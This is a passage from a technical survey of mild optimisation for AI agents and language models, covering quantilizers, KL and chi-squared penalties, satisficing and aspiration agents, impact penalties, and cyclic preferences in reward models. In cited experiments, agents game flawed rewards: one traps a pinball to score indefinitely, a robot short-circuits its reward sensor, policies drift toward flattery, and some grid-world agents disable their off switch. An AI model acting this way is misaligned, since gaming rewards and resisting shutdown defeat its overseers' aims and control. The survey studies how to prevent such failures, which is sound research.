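*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers, and might build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. This is a reasonable answer for a base distribution of everyday human actions, but less so for one drawn from engineers who routinely use optimisation software.

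Carey's experiments gave mixed results. In three simulated tasks, agents learned from human demonstrations and a flawed reward:

| Task | Flawed reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Moving to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely |

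The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring demonstrations, beat the maximisers in all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The theory would suggest the opposite, because Video Pinball was the only task in which the hidden value could never be positive. Carey points out that the agents only approximated true quantilizers, since they learned from a limited sample of demonstrations. The experiments support limiting optimisation but give little evidence that a quantilizer improves on copying people.

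### When some rewards are simply false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a different kind of error, in which the observed reward is correct in most states and arbitrarily wrong in a few. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward, so a robot that maximised observed reward would stay there.

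Their quantilizing agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction f of the states have false rewards. The analysis assumes that good states are plentiful enough that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states then make the list, and at most f/(1 − δ) of those on the list are false. In the worst case, the false ones are worth 0 and the others δ, so the average true reward is at least

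δ · (1 − f / (1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √f)². Compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step if 0.1% of states have false rewards, and at most about 0.53 if 10% do. Everitt and colleagues prove that under the same conditions, even a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for false rewards can lose almost 1 per step.

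Whether randomness helps depends on what the agent randomises over. In another of their examples, one action leads to a state worth almost 1, while many other actions lead to a single state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. An agent that adds randomness to its actions nearly always ends up in the worthless state, while an agent that chooses randomly between the two states ends up there half the time. Chatbots could have the same problem. If a reference policy has a thousand ways of wording one flattering answer and only one way of wording an honest one, picking a wording at random will nearly always produce flattery.

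The guarantee relies on the agent being able to reach any state and stay there, which Everitt and colleagues admit is rarely possible outside toy problems. They also define a more general agent that chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, but they say it would need too much data, memory and computation for practical use.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

Divergences other than KL can also penalise departure from the reference policy. Wu, Shi and colleagues list several in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), including the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over responses drawn from the reference policy π₀.

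The two treat rare responses very differently. A 0.1-quantilizer makes the top tenth of responses ten times as likely, which puts it at a KL divergence of 2.3 and a chi-squared divergence of 9. Now suppose the reference policy gives a certain harmful response once in a million times. These are the highest probabilities that the response could have under three limits, all of which the quantilizer just meets:

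| Limit | Highest probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|
| No response more than ten times as likely as before | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 | 20% |

Raising the probability of a response from a tiny ε to p adds about p · log(p/ε) to the KL divergence and about p²/ε to the chi-squared divergence. Making ε a thousand times smaller multiplies the chi-squared increase by a thousand but adds only about 7p to the KL increase.

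With a chi-squared penalty of weight β, the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, 1 + (r(y) − c) / 2β),

where c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability therefore grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. In Gans's example, average acceptability peaks at 0.88 with this penalty. At β = 0.005 it is still 0.86, compared with 0.555 under the KL penalty. The penalty delays the failure without preventing it, however, and at β = 0.0002 the policy always gives response 3.

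Chi-squared divergence also yields a guarantee for correlated proxies. Measure the estimated and true rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. For any policy π,

average true reward ≥ ρ · (average estimated reward) − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from the reference policy. The reason is that the part of the true reward that the estimate does not predict has a variance of 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of this part by at most its standard deviation times √χ².

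For a policy that always gives response 1, χ² is 1.04 and the formula guarantees an acceptability of at least 0.80, compared with an actual value of 0.9. For a policy that always gives response 3, χ² is 49 and the guarantee drops to 0.39, just below the actual 0.4. A developer who knew only the correlation could tell that the first policy was an improvement and that the second might perform very badly.

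A pure chi-squared penalty can reduce the probability of low-scoring responses to exactly zero. Adding a KL term prevents this while still strongly penalising increases in the probability of rare responses. Wu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues in which this mixed penalty led to less overoptimisation than KL alone.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high estimated reward while being no better than the starting model. This is possible because a policy can make rare responses with greatly overestimated rewards more likely while barely increasing its KL divergence from the starting model.

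Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that a reference response has an error above t is 1/t³. A new policy usually behaves like the reference policy, but with probability 1/√t it gives a response whose error exceeds t:

| t | Chance of such a response before | Chance after | Gain in estimated reward, at least | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
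| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 100 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 10¹² |

Further down the table, the estimated reward grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. No fixed β can prevent this, because the gain in estimated reward always exceeds the penalty once t is large enough. The average true reward hardly changes, since the policy rarely gives an unusual response (once in a thousand times in the last row). A chi-squared penalty does stop the estimated reward from growing without limit, because it increases much faster than the gain.

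Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for light-tailed errors, where relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy achieve an arbitrarily high true reward. They searched existing reward models for extreme scores, and the results were consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those models, but they warn that later sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

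As with direct selection, light tails are not enough to prevent failure if the error depends on the true reward. Gans's estimated rewards all lie between 0.48 and 0.64, so they have no tail, yet weakening the KL penalty still leads to the worst response. Measuring a reward model's tails cannot detect this kind of failure.

### Current training and early stopping

KL remains the standard penalty where developers use learned rewards. Wu and colleagues write that most RLHF methods still rely on it, and that work on other divergences is recent and experimental. As noted earlier, though, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

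Early stopping needs no penalty because the developer saves copies of the policy during training, tests each one and keeps the best. A KL penalty changes the policy that training ends with, whereas early stopping selects one from partway through, so its success depends on whether the policy learns useful behaviour before it learns to exploit errors in the reward model. It also depends on testing with something better than the reward model, and on testing often. In the legal experiment described earlier, accuracy had already dropped sharply by step 45, so testing every 50 steps would not have been often enough.

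Gans gives a reason to optimise weakly even if the estimated reward is accurate. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for caution, and another scores the reverse. A developer who weights helpfulness at 0.6 and caution at 0.4 values the first at 0.70 and the second at 0.60. If the model is equally likely to give either response at first, training with β = 0.01 makes it give the first almost every time. A user with the opposite weights then almost always gets the response she values at 0.60, although before training the model was just as likely to give her the one she values at 0.70.

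Gans therefore recommends keeping the model's responses varied and choosing among them once the user's priorities are known. This requires generating several responses for each prompt. If that is too slow or expensive, building the preferences into the policy can work better, and in that case Gans advises a larger β.

### How much information would a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much the designer would have to communicate for full optimisation to be safe. In their model, the designer supplies a fixed estimated reward for outcomes, and a highly capable agent then learns how the world works and maximises that reward.

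Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of acting in ignorance. An agent can follow the best policy available without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Alternatively, a capable agent can maximise an arbitrary reward function, which may require changing the world in ways nobody wants. The researchers assume that the second is far worse, and they call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold v between the values of these two outcomes.

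Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information, in bits, that a safe estimated reward must contain about the true one:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(v ‖ u).

The number u is slightly above the average value of maximising an arbitrary reward. KL(v ‖ u) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried.

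A simplified case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. All outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer does not know which one, so the estimated reward must rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups. Each group requires about KL(v ‖ u) bits, so the total is about KL(v ‖ u)/p bits.

With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two responses conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need billions of comparisons, whereas the largest experiment described earlier used 300,000.

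The figure, about 290 megabytes, is less daunting if other sources count. Developers train language models on far more text than that, and the text contains a great deal about what people value. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger totals because they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes. Nobody has measured u or p for a real system, so the theorem supports their conclusion only as far as these guesses are right.

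The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout in January is bad gives the agent no information about a blackout in February. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same reward. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of attaining any outcome in a group. They argue that p may stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But this version still assumes that the groups' rewards are independent, while people's values are closely related across groups. A reward model that has learned why blackouts are bad can generalise to a failure of the water supply. How much this reduces the required information is an open question.

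Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, concerns an agent that maximises the estimated reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can supply, there is an estimated reward within that limit, and a strength of optimisation, for which the agent does better on average than the best uninformed policy. This holds whenever the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

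The proof constructs the estimate by shrinking the true reward and adding independent noise. Such an estimate has a positive covariance with the true reward, so the first small step of optimisation helps, as in Gans's example. The theorem does not apply to every estimate, and optimising one with a negative covariance would make results worse from the start. The proof also covers only a small step, so it does not show where the improvement ends or how to find the right strength.

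In practice, the developer has to look for that point by testing, and the results depend on which policy produces the test responses. Response 3 would make up about two of 100 responses from Gans's reference policy, few enough that a reviewer could easily dismiss them as oddities, but about 23 of 100 from the policy trained with β = 0.01.

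## Can an agent aim for a target level instead of a maximum?

Weak optimisation still treats a higher estimated reward as better and only limits how far the agent pursues it. A designer could instead give the agent a target level, called an aspiration, and no reason to exceed it.

The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he takes the first that is at least $15,000. Simon later named this satisficing.

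The same article works out the best acceptance price, which on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must accept the third if he rejects the first two. He should accept no less than $16,250 on the first day and $15,000 on the second. But he can calculate these prices only if he knows the distribution of future offers. Otherwise, he starts high and adjusts his price as offers come in. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon adds that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

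Simon's rule also works for goals without a common unit. Someone comparing jobs can set separate minimums for salary, climate and prestige. There may be no job that meets all three. If there are several, her choice depends on which one she finds first.

### Why "good enough" permits extreme plans

Unlike a house seller choosing among buyers' offers, a capable AI can invent its own options. *Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI that has to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing from a second pink car. But it still prefers a 0.9999 probability of success to 0.999, so it would turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that made it slightly more likely that at least one was pink. Maximising the probability of reaching a target is still maximisation, with a reward function that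 takes only two values.

The designer could instead accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This permits a mild plan, but also an extreme one with an expected utility of 0.99999999.

These two versions of "good enough" can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent wants at least 20 paperclips. One plan yields 20 for certain, and another has a 90% chance of yielding an astronomical number and a 10% chance of yielding none. An agent that maximises the probability of reaching 20 takes the certain plan. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that an agent that requires an *expected* number of at least 20 could take either plan.

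Armstrong worries in that post that an agent able to modify itself could reach its target by becoming a maximiser. Another commenter thinks the more common danger is that the agent builds a helper that keeps gathering resources without limit after the agent has reached its target. Arbital similarly argues that a satisficer approves of other ways of choosing as well as its own. These arguments show that a threshold allows such behaviour, but they don't establish that an agent would choose it. A satisficer's behaviour is undefined until someone specifies how it picks among acceptable plans.

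Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* adds conditions to satisficing, for example that the agent should not effectively help a maximiser of the same utility function or have large impacts for small gains. His *Agents that don't become maximisers* considers agents that maximise some function f of expected utility. If f(x) = −(x − 20)², the best expected utility is exactly 20. Becoming a maximiser would overshoot that target, so the agent has a reason not to. It might still go to great lengths to hit 20 exactly, but a target range removes most of the incentive to do so.

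### Passing a target forward

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his collaborators have developed agents that aim for a target level. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents the most general version. The agent has a model of how its actions change some measured quantity, and its task is to bring the expected total of that quantity to a given value or into a given range.

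An agent could meet a target for the expected total by randomising between the policy with the highest expected total and the one with the lowest, but this could be disastrous. If asked to restore the pre-industrial global temperature, the agent might toss a weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions and updates the target after every step.

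Suppose an agent has to bring home six eggs on average. The market sells boxes of four, and each customer has to buy one, two or three boxes. The bus reaches the market before closing time with probability 3/4.

| First action | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the market | 4 | 12 |
| Take the bus | 3 | 9 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The agent calculates these limits by working backwards from the end of the task. Both walking and taking the bus can average six eggs. Suppose it takes the bus:

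1. The target of 6 is halfway between the bus's limits of 3 and 9.
2. The agent keeps this halfway position whatever happens next. If the market is open, the new limits are 4 and 12, so the new target is 8. If the market is closed, both limits are 0, and so is the target.
3. At the market, the agent buys two boxes.

The average is 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 0 = 6. An agent that aimed for exactly six eggs at the market would average only 4.5 overall, because it would not make up for the days when it arrived too late.

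In general, let low and high be the limits for an action or a state. The agent calculates

λ = (target − low(action)) / (high(action) − low(action))

and sets the target in the next state to

low(state) + λ · (high(state) − low(state)).

Since λ lies between 0 and 1, the new target is always feasible. If nothing is gained during the step, the average of the new targets over the possible next states equals the old target, because the limits for an action are the averages of the limits for the states it leads to. Any gain during the step is added to both sides.

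If no single action can achieve the target on average, the agent alternates at random between one that falls short and one that overshoots. Suppose the target is an average of two eggs, taking the bus leads to an average of at least three, and staying at home leads to none. The agent can take the bus two times out of three, aiming for the minimum average of three, and stay at home otherwise.

### Several criteria at once

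Dima and colleagues extend the method to several metrics, so the target becomes a set of acceptable combinations. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The set must be convex, meaning that the average of any two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

The combinations an agent can achieve on average also form a convex set, but its shape can be very complicated. The algorithm approximates it from the inside with a simplex (a triangle for two metrics, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner is the average result of one reference policy, so d metrics require d + 1 policies. The agent tracks its position within the simplex much as the egg buyer tracks λ. At each step, it shifts the target set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what each candidate action can achieve.

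The expected totals are guaranteed to fall within the target set if the agent's model is correct, the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one, and the target set overlaps the simplex. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in their simulations the number of attempts needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of metrics.

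The method never adds the metrics together. In the earlier example with reward functions R1 and R2, tripling R2 changed which option had the highest average. If the designer sets a minimum for each instead, tripling R2 also triples its minimum, and the same options remain acceptable. She still has to choose the minimums.

The guarantee covers only averages, so an agent asked for ten pieces of fruit might bring none half the time and twenty the other half. A designer can discourage this by having the agent prefer actions that reduce the variance. The designer can also use the probabilities of events as metrics, for instance by requiring at least a 95% chance that a parcel arrives and at most a 1% chance that the agent breaks something while delivering it.

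### Using the remaining freedom for safety

A maximiser usually has one best action, but many actions may be compatible with a target. At each step, Dima and colleagues' agent freely picks one candidate from all its actions, along with others that can compensate for it. It then calculates the probabilities of taking each candidate that keep the average on target while making the freely chosen one as likely as possible. Because the first pick is free, it can be based on safety criteria.

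One criterion is the disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. For each state s, it satisfies

H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the available actions a, and H(s, a) adds the unpredictability of the action's immediate result to the average disordering potential of the next state. In a world without chance, H is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. A corridor from which two futures are possible has an H of 0.7, and a control room from which a thousand are possible has an H of 6.9. The criterion tells the agent to stay out of the control room if it can do its job from the corridor.

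Under other criteria, the agent favours actions close to a default policy, measured by KL divergence, or chooses at random among adequate actions. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria, since that could also have unintended consequences. They suggest making lower-scoring actions more likely without always picking the lowest.

### Penalising impact

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a safety criterion called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Suppose designers give a factory robot the wrong reward function. They can correct it later, but that won't repair any expensive equipment the robot has already broken. Under AUP, the robot should avoid changing how well it could pursue other goals, in the hope that this preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

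The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect under the i-th auxiliary function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ is a weight chosen by the designer. Suppose doing nothing leaves the agent able to collect 10, 8 and 2 under three auxiliary functions, and pushing a crate changes this to 4, 9 and 2. The changes add up to 7, which is 35% of the original total of 20. With λ = 0.67, pushing the crate costs about 0.23.

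Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds with 30 random auxiliary functions. Passing meant achieving the best available outcome:

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary maximiser | AUP with a model of the world | AUP without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling its off switch | Fail | Pass | Fail |
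| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues found that five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects, and they infer from this that an agent's ability to pursue one goal is closely linked to its ability to pursue others.

The version without a model failed the off-switch test because the effect of disabling the switch is delayed. Consider an auxiliary function that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With the discounting used in the experiment, staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent can still disable the switch at the next step, doing nothing now is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. With a model, the agent can compare disabling the switch with several steps of doing nothing, which would lead to shutdown.

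The agent's behaviour also depends on how the penalty is defined. When Turner and colleagues compared the effects of each action with the starting state, the agent blocked the pallet to keep things as they were. When they compared them with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the conveyor belt to be destroyed. When they penalised only losses of ability, the agent disabled its off switch, because staying on increased what it could achieve.

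AUP also has drawbacks. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes a task that ends when it reaches the goal, because ending the episode reduces every Qᵢ to zero and the resulting penalty exceeds the reward of 1. The method assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car on a motorway. The successful version had a perfect model of its tiny environment.

Arbital objects more generally to impact penalties because an agent that tries as hard as it can to minimise impact will search for extreme ways of doing so, and could exploit even a subtle flaw in the measure. According to Arbital, some measures would probably also count good long-term outcomes as high impact. It recommends combining an impact penalty with a small, achievable goal and an agent that does not try too hard to achieve the goal or minimise impact. AUP supplies only the penalty, since the agent still maximises its adjusted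 reward.

### Learning to hit a target

Dima and colleagues' algorithm needs a model of the world. Heitzig's group had first tried to train aspiration agents by reinforcement learning, with mixed results. The simplest agents chose actions whose estimated value lay a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. Total reward rose in proportion to this fraction in repeated choices between slot machines, but roughly with its square in a boat-racing game. Because the relationship differed between tasks, a designer could not reliably choose the fraction that would produce a target reward.

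Agents that passed a target forward had a different problem. Early in training, they underestimated how much reward was available. Whatever their target, they began each episode with maximising actions and overshot. Later in training, they learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode.

An aspiration agent needs accurate value estimates, whereas an ordinary maximiser only needs estimates that rank the best action first. Learning the upper and lower limits separately for a million steps instead of 100,000 improved the results in the slot-machine and boat-racing tasks. The agents still performed poorly in an empty grid, possibly because the agent used to learn the upper limit headed for the exit while the one used for the lower limit stayed in a corner, so neither learned much about the places in between. Dima and colleagues nevertheless describe preliminary results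 with a single metric as promising.

### Satisficing in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing while a language model is writing its answer. The method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while requiring other rewards, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold on average. It adjusts the probability of each next token by a weighted sum of all the rewards. The weight on harmlessness is zero if harmlessness would reach its threshold anyway.

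To find a threshold, the researchers scored responses with a harmlessness reward model whose scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless, which suggested that raising the score further would bring little benefit. In a test with helpfulness as the main goal, SITAlign beat the best earlier method for combining rewards by 22.3% in GPT-4's win-or-tie ratings.

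However, an average can hide a harmful response. Nine responses scoring −8 and one scoring −36 average −10.8, which meets the threshold. SITAlign also maximises estimated helpfulness, so it can still overoptimise that reward.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, use thresholds for every goal. Their small model (0.6 billion parameters) decides which action a software agent may take. It scores each proposed action from 0 to 4 on four goals, such as security and speed. Following a theory by the economist Reinhard Selten, it raises the aspiration level for the most urgent goal when the options allow, and lowers the level for a less important goal when no option is good enough, but never below a fixed floor. If every option breaches a floor, the model rejects them all. For example, it does this when the only proposals for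 fixing a server are to wipe a live database or to crack the administrator's password.

The comparison model was the same size but had the goals and floors written into its prompt. It did better than Hegelich and colleagues' model on one test, with 85.5% correct against 81.5%, and worse on another, with 78.1% against 83.0%. In one part of the second test, Hegelich and colleagues' model rejected every option in 29% of the cases that included a safe one. The floors also depend on accurate scores, because an action that the model wrongly rates as secure will pass.

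### When the estimated reward is wrong

A target does not by itself protect against errors in the estimated reward. In Gans's example with three chatbot responses, the estimated rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, while the true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the target is an average estimated reward of 0.62. The chatbot can meet this target by always giving response 1, which has an acceptability of 0.9. It can also meet the target by giving response 2 one time in eight and response 3 otherwise, which has an average acceptability of 0.425. A maximiser would always give response 3, which has an only slightly lower acceptability of 0.4.

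How the agent chooses among acceptable policies therefore matters as much as the target. If it chooses the one with the lowest KL divergence from the reference policy, the result is the optimal KL-regularised policy for some β. In this example, a target of 0.619 corresponds to β = 0.035 and an acceptability of 0.86. Setting the target is then equivalent to setting β, and a lower target corresponds to a larger β. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a reason to set a lower target: the gap between optimising the ideal reward and optimising the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

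Simon's stopping rule also works well here. If the chatbot draws responses from the reference policy until one has an estimated reward of at least 0.6, it gives response 1 in 96% of cases, and the average acceptability is 0.88. This is equivalent to a quantilizer that keeps the top 51% of responses, so the expected harm is at most about twice that of the reference policy. This protection disappears if a powerful search procedure proposes the responses instead of the reference policy.

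When errors are heavy-tailed, a target for average estimated reward offers little protection. A policy can reach the target by occasionally giving a hugely overrated response while its true reward hardly changes, as in the earlier example of a failing KL penalty.

Requiring each response's estimated reward to fall within a range rules out suspiciously high scores, which may come from errors in the estimate. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are never below 1, and the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Options with an estimated reward of 2 then have an average true reward of 0.71, compared with 0.54 for options with an estimate of 10, so the designer would do better to aim for 2 than for the maximum. If errors and true rewards are independent and normal, however, the average true reward keeps rising with the estimate, and aiming below the maximum reduces it.

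Thresholds are harder to set for learned rewards because comparisons do not fix the rewards' zero point, so a threshold of −12 might be lenient for one prompt and strict for another. Developers can calibrate the threshold for each type of prompt against human judgements or a better judge. They can also define it relative to the reference policy's responses, for example as the score that only one in five of them reaches.

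## What can be optimised when preferences contradict one another?

Aiming for a target level, like the other methods described so far, requires a score for each option. If preferences are circular, no set of scores matches them, and a reward model can only approximate them as closely as possible. Several research groups therefore train directly on comparisons between responses instead of using scores.

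### One inconsistent person or several consistent ones

Suppose a patient compares three treatments and prefers whichever is better on more attributes:

| Treatment | Risk of immediate death | Extra years of life | Days with migraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

*Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes an experiment in which students chose between treatments with three attributes. The researchers set the attribute values so that anyone who followed a particular decision rule would prefer treatment A to B, B to C and C to A.

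Groups can do the same, with people in place of attributes. Suppose ten people rank three answers to a question:

| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | C, A, B |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, B, A |

Of the ten people, 70% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, a pattern voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. The patient might revise her choices if someone pointed out that they were circular, but the ten people have nothing to revise because each of them is consistent. Collecting more labels from them would only confirm the cycle.

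### How common are cycles?

Careless answers alone produce some cycles. If a person with a consistent ranking picks the wrong option with probability e in each of three comparisons, her answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). This probability is 9% if her error rate is 10%, and 25% if she tosses a coin each time.

Measured rates of intransitivity in individuals are about this low. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, people compared their motives two at a time, and 8% of 2,223 sets of three comparisons were intransitive, all of them from about a third of the participants. Even when they ordered ages, heights and weights, which have an obvious correct order, 2.6% of the sets were intransitive. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* studied 94 students, who could also call two motives equally important. Their average rate was 4%, and about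 60% of them had no violations.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps to separate errors from genuine cycles. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports an experiment in which people made each choice 15 times. Their answers varied, but most people's choices fitted a model with a consistent ranking and some randomness. However, Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) reanalysed two datasets using response times as well as choice frequencies, and concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations were genuine. The number of cycles found also depends on the test. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary, criticised the brain study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for classifying people with an index that was not based on a model of choice. Genuine cycles therefore seem to occur in some individuals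 but to be uncommon, and *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* likewise describes violations as relatively scarce.

Pooling preferences across people makes cycles more likely. If everyone in a large group ranked the options at random, the chance that no option would beat every other by majority would be 9% with three options and 49% with ten. Real opinions are less random, but a chatbot has far more than ten possible responses. The rate of cycles in real preference datasets is hard to measure because, as Halpern and colleagues note, the data cover few of the possible comparisons.

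AI judges produce cycles too. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model compare responses to 100 prompts, and found frequent cycles once there were enough responses per prompt. Asking about one checklist item at a time reduced but did not eliminate the cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that even GPT-4 is markedly intransitive as a judge, and that an earlier attempt to fix this with six prompt templates had little success.

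A judge can also be inconsistent without producing a full cycle, so *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures how far each win rate is from the value the other two imply. For the ten people, the win rates are 70% for A over B and 60% for B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these imply 78% for A over C, but the actual figure is 40%.

More capable models appear to be more consistent. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle in the models' own choices. Part of this correlation reflects position bias, a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. Among the 14 models left after excluding those with the strongest bias, the correlation was −0.60 and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

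### What a reward model does with a cycle

Suppose a Bradley–Terry reward model can assign any reward to any response, and the data contain unlimited comparisons. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which means that

average predicted win rate of y = average actual win rate of y.

Both averages run over the responses that y might face in the data. The predicted win rate rises with the reward of y, so the rewards rank responses by their actual average win rates. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. With evenly sampled comparisons, the ten people's preferences give these results:

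| Answer | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.13 |
| C | 50% | 0 |
| B | 45% | −0.13 |

The reward model ranks A first and predicts that 53% prefer A to C, although 60% actually prefer C. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, the best KL-regularised policy with β = 0.1 gives A 75% of the time. With β = 0.01, it almost always gives A.

The Borda rule has a rationale, since it favours responses that compare well with many alternatives. Halpern and colleagues add that critics think it rewards blandness for the same reason. A more serious problem is that the average depends on which alternatives are in the data. Language models often produce several wordings of the same answer. Suppose people are indifferent between the wordings, and one of the three answers appears in three of them:

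| Answer with three wordings | Average win rate of A | Of B | Of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 45% | 50% | A |
| A | 52.5% | 37.5% | 55% | C |
| B | 62.5% | 47.5% | 45% | A |
| C | 47.5% | 52.5% | 50% | B |

Adding wordings of an answer helps whichever answer beats it, so any of the three answers can win without anyone's preferences changing. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closest to it. Three wordings of one answer then share roughly the weight of a single response. But the result depends on how we choose to measure closeness.

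Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. Responses that win more majority contests then receive higher rewards, so A, B and C tie with one win each.

A further problem is that real reward models cannot set each response's reward independently. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that a model that computes the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even if every labeller prefers the lower-ranked one. This can happen because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may get this one wrong.

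*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a useful approximation, and its data pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model. Agreement with human judgements was 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for labels from people alone. The method is sensible when cycles come from mistakes, but for the ten people it would delete accurate information about what some of them want.

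### A lottery that no answer beats

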